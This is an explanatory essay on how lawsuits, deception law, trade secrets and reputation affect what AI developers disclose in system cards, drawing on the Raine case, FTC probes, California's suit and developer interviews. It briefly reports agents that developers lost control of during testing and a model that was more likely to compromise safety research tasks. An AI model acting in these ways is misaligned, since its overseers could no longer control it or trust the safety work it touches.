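Only the state can enforce the Illinois law, but people who say that a chatbot harmed them can still sue under older laws. In a negligence case, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The company's own tests can be evidence for either side.

American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer's test finds a flaw that the developer expects to cause $20 million in harm and could fix for $2 million. The test is evidence of reasonable care if the developer fixes the flaw, but if it releases the model unchanged, the test shows that it knew about the danger and could have afforded to prevent it. In California, a jury can also award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded people's safety.

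A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the developer not run the test at all. That is risky, because California's product liability law can require a manufacturer to warn of dangers that were knowable at the time, even if the manufacturer never looked for them. Keeping results private also gives limited protection, since people who sue can often obtain internal documents. But most people harmed by a product never sue, and publishing a bad result may alert some of them to a possible claim.

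Liability may help explain why developers so seldom report memorization, which they could test with the software they already have. An extraction test that finds phone numbers in a model's output can also find novels and news articles. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, it used as evidence articles that the company's models had reproduced. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. Reuel and colleagues suggest that fear of revealing unlawful uses of data has also limited adoption of standard forms for documenting datasets. Google nevertheless published a memorization test for Gemma 3, so the legal risk doesn't deter every developer.

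### Did a lawsuit lead to the tests for dependence?

OpenAI published its first scores for emotional reliance two months after a family sued it over their son's suicide, which might suggest that the lawsuit prompted the tests. The order of events is more complicated:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 and says in the card that it is working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress |
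| August 26 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April, sue OpenAI |
| October 3 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model |
| October 27 | OpenAI publishes the new tests and their results |

OpenAI made the promise 19 days before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have caused it. OpenAI also presented the October update as the result of the work it had mentioned in August, and said that more than 170 mental health experts had helped. If it had started recruiting them after the lawsuit, it would have had only 38 days before the update, though it may already have known many of them. It had also studied dependence with the MIT Media Lab earlier in the year.

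The sequence doesn't show that OpenAI would have published the same results at the same time without the lawsuit. OpenAI gave no deadline in August, so nobody outside the company can tell whether October was early, late or on schedule. The lawsuit may have led OpenAI to bring in more staff or its executives to publish the scores. Fear of lawsuits could also have influenced the original promise, because in October 2024 a mother had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's death. Other pressures make it harder to isolate the effect of the Raine case. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children.

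Google's record suggests that a lawsuit alone isn't enough to make a company cover mental health in its reports. Google was a defendant in the 2024 Character.AI case, yet mental health doesn't appear in any heading in the first 92 pages of its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence, because the case concerned another company's chatbot and Google may report mental health tests elsewhere. Dated project plans from inside OpenAI would be much stronger evidence, and the Raine case could make some of them public.

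### Could a statement in a card be deceptive?

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law.

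*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If true, this is a serious gap, but not necessarily a deception. A court would need to know whether OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete count, and whether both figures are based on the same period and the same definition of "lost control".

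The state is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If a court counted each of the 54 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to roughly $270,000 (54 × $2,500 × 2), which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each misled customer, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The state is also asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, and these could matter more than the penalties.

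The FTC is investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In October 2026 it demanded documents about safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Axios). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the agency also asked for marketing materials, which suggests it may compare the companies' public claims with their internal records.

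The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A system card would most clearly meet this test if it reported a safety score that the company knew was false. An honest mistake that the company promptly corrects, such as the wrong model name in Anthropic's Fable 5 card, is a much weaker case for deception.

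A reassuring summary above a bad result is harder to judge. The FTC has long held that accurate fine print doesn't necessarily make up for a misleading headline. The CAISS reviewers made a similar complaint when they said Anthropic had disclosed safety regressions quietly, but they did not accuse the company of breaking the law. Few ordinary customers read a 319-page card, but many more see its figures on a product page, where a claim of deception would be easier to make.

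Under deception law, omitting a subject is usually safer for a developer than disclosing only part of it. A card without a carbon figure doesn't mislead anyone about carbon unless the developer claims elsewhere that the model is environmentally friendly. But a company that reports three good results on mental health and leaves out a fourth, bad one may create a false impression. The law therefore gives developers a reason to be accurate about the subjects they discuss, but also to discuss fewer of them.

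SB 53 bans materially misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The ban would not cover a misleading claim about bias, though the state could still challenge one under its general consumer law.

### What ten developers said in interviews

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people involved in developing, evaluating or governing AI models at for-profit and nonprofit developers. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes, and the paper doesn't name the participants.

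One interviewee from a for-profit company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias isn't a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

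A third interviewee said toxic content gets more attention than bias because business customers worry about embarrassment. They already treat toxic output as a corporate risk, but see less risk to their reputation in bias or unequal performance. A chatbot that ranks women's job applications slightly lower may go unnoticed for years, even if it does more harm than one that insults a customer, which can produce a damaging screenshot within minutes.

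The interviews are valuable because companies rarely admit such motives in public. But ten people can't represent an industry, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they heard too little from smaller organizations and from outside Europe and North America. Readers also can't tell which companies the interviewees worked for. The interviewee who discussed product adoption and bias referred to "places like OpenAI and Anthropic", so they may have worked elsewhere. The remark about the environment was about companies in general, so it may be an informed guess rather than an account of a decision the speaker had seen.

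The survey's figures show that most of the fall in reporting on bias came between 2023 and 2024, before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the political climate that the interviewee described can't explain much of it. That climate may have affected which kinds of bias developers discuss. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were ideologically neutral, which gave developers a commercial reason to test for political even-handedness.

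The explanation about the environment fits the record better. In 2025 Google published its energy use per prompt in a paper that also reported a 33-fold fall in that figure. Companies may be more willing to publish an environmental figure when it makes them look good. However, Google also discloses the rising electricity use of its data centers, so fear of bad publicity isn't the whole explanation.

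Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the EU code, so she isn't a neutral observer of regulation. Her role is relevant when weighing the paper's recommendation of mandatory disclosure, but it doesn't undermine the quotations.

### Trade secrets

Developers also have a competitive reason for secrecy. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and how it built the dataset. Anyone estimating the model's energy use or looking for copyrighted sources would have needed some of these facts.

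A competitor can use an energy figure to estimate the size and cost of a training run. Training Llama 3.1 took about 23.7 million kWh. Dividing that by the data center's overhead (1.1) and the power of each chip (0.7 kW) gives about 30.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $62 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Meta gave away the finished model, so it had less reason to hide its energy use than a company that sells access to its models.

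Trade secrecy could also explain why environmental reporting fell sharply in 2023, as chatbots became valuable products, although the mix of developers in the survey changed too. Secrecy explains the missing labor information much less well, because a rival would learn little about a model from the lowest hourly wage paid to its data labelers. Developers more likely leave that wage out to avoid embarrassment.

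### Why companies publish damaging results anyway

Liability and reputation don't decide everything, or the cards would contain very little bad news. In October 2025, while the Raine family was suing it, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In August 2026 it reported that failures on a self-harm test had tripled for a model it released the same day. Future plaintiffs could use either figure against the company. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

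Some bad news also works as advertising. A Critical rating for hacking shows customers and investors that a model is extremely capable. The self-harm result had no such benefit, so it is better evidence that OpenAI sometimes publishes against its own interest. Companies may do this because they expect the facts to come out anyway, because their employees insist on it, or because admitting small problems makes their other claims more believable.

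But the public sees only the damaging results that companies chose to release, and doesn't know how many others they withheld. If California proves the allegation about 80 incidents and 27 disclosures, readers will have less reason to treat the bad news in OpenAI's cards as a sign that the company reports everything important.

Investors will soon add to these pressures. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC's demand reached Anthropic on the day the company was pitching its planned stock market listing. A listed company has more to lose from a bad test result, because its share price may fall, and also from hiding one, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

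Reuel and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal protections for developers that report in good faith. The EU code already has a limited version, since its signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A safe harbor could make companies more willing to publish results on dependence or memorization, but they would still have reason to hide embarrassingly low wages and commercially valuable secrets. Keeping courts from treating publication itself as an admission could improve the cards, but if the law also protected the decision to release a model despite a bad result, companies could avoid responsibility by disclosing the danger first.
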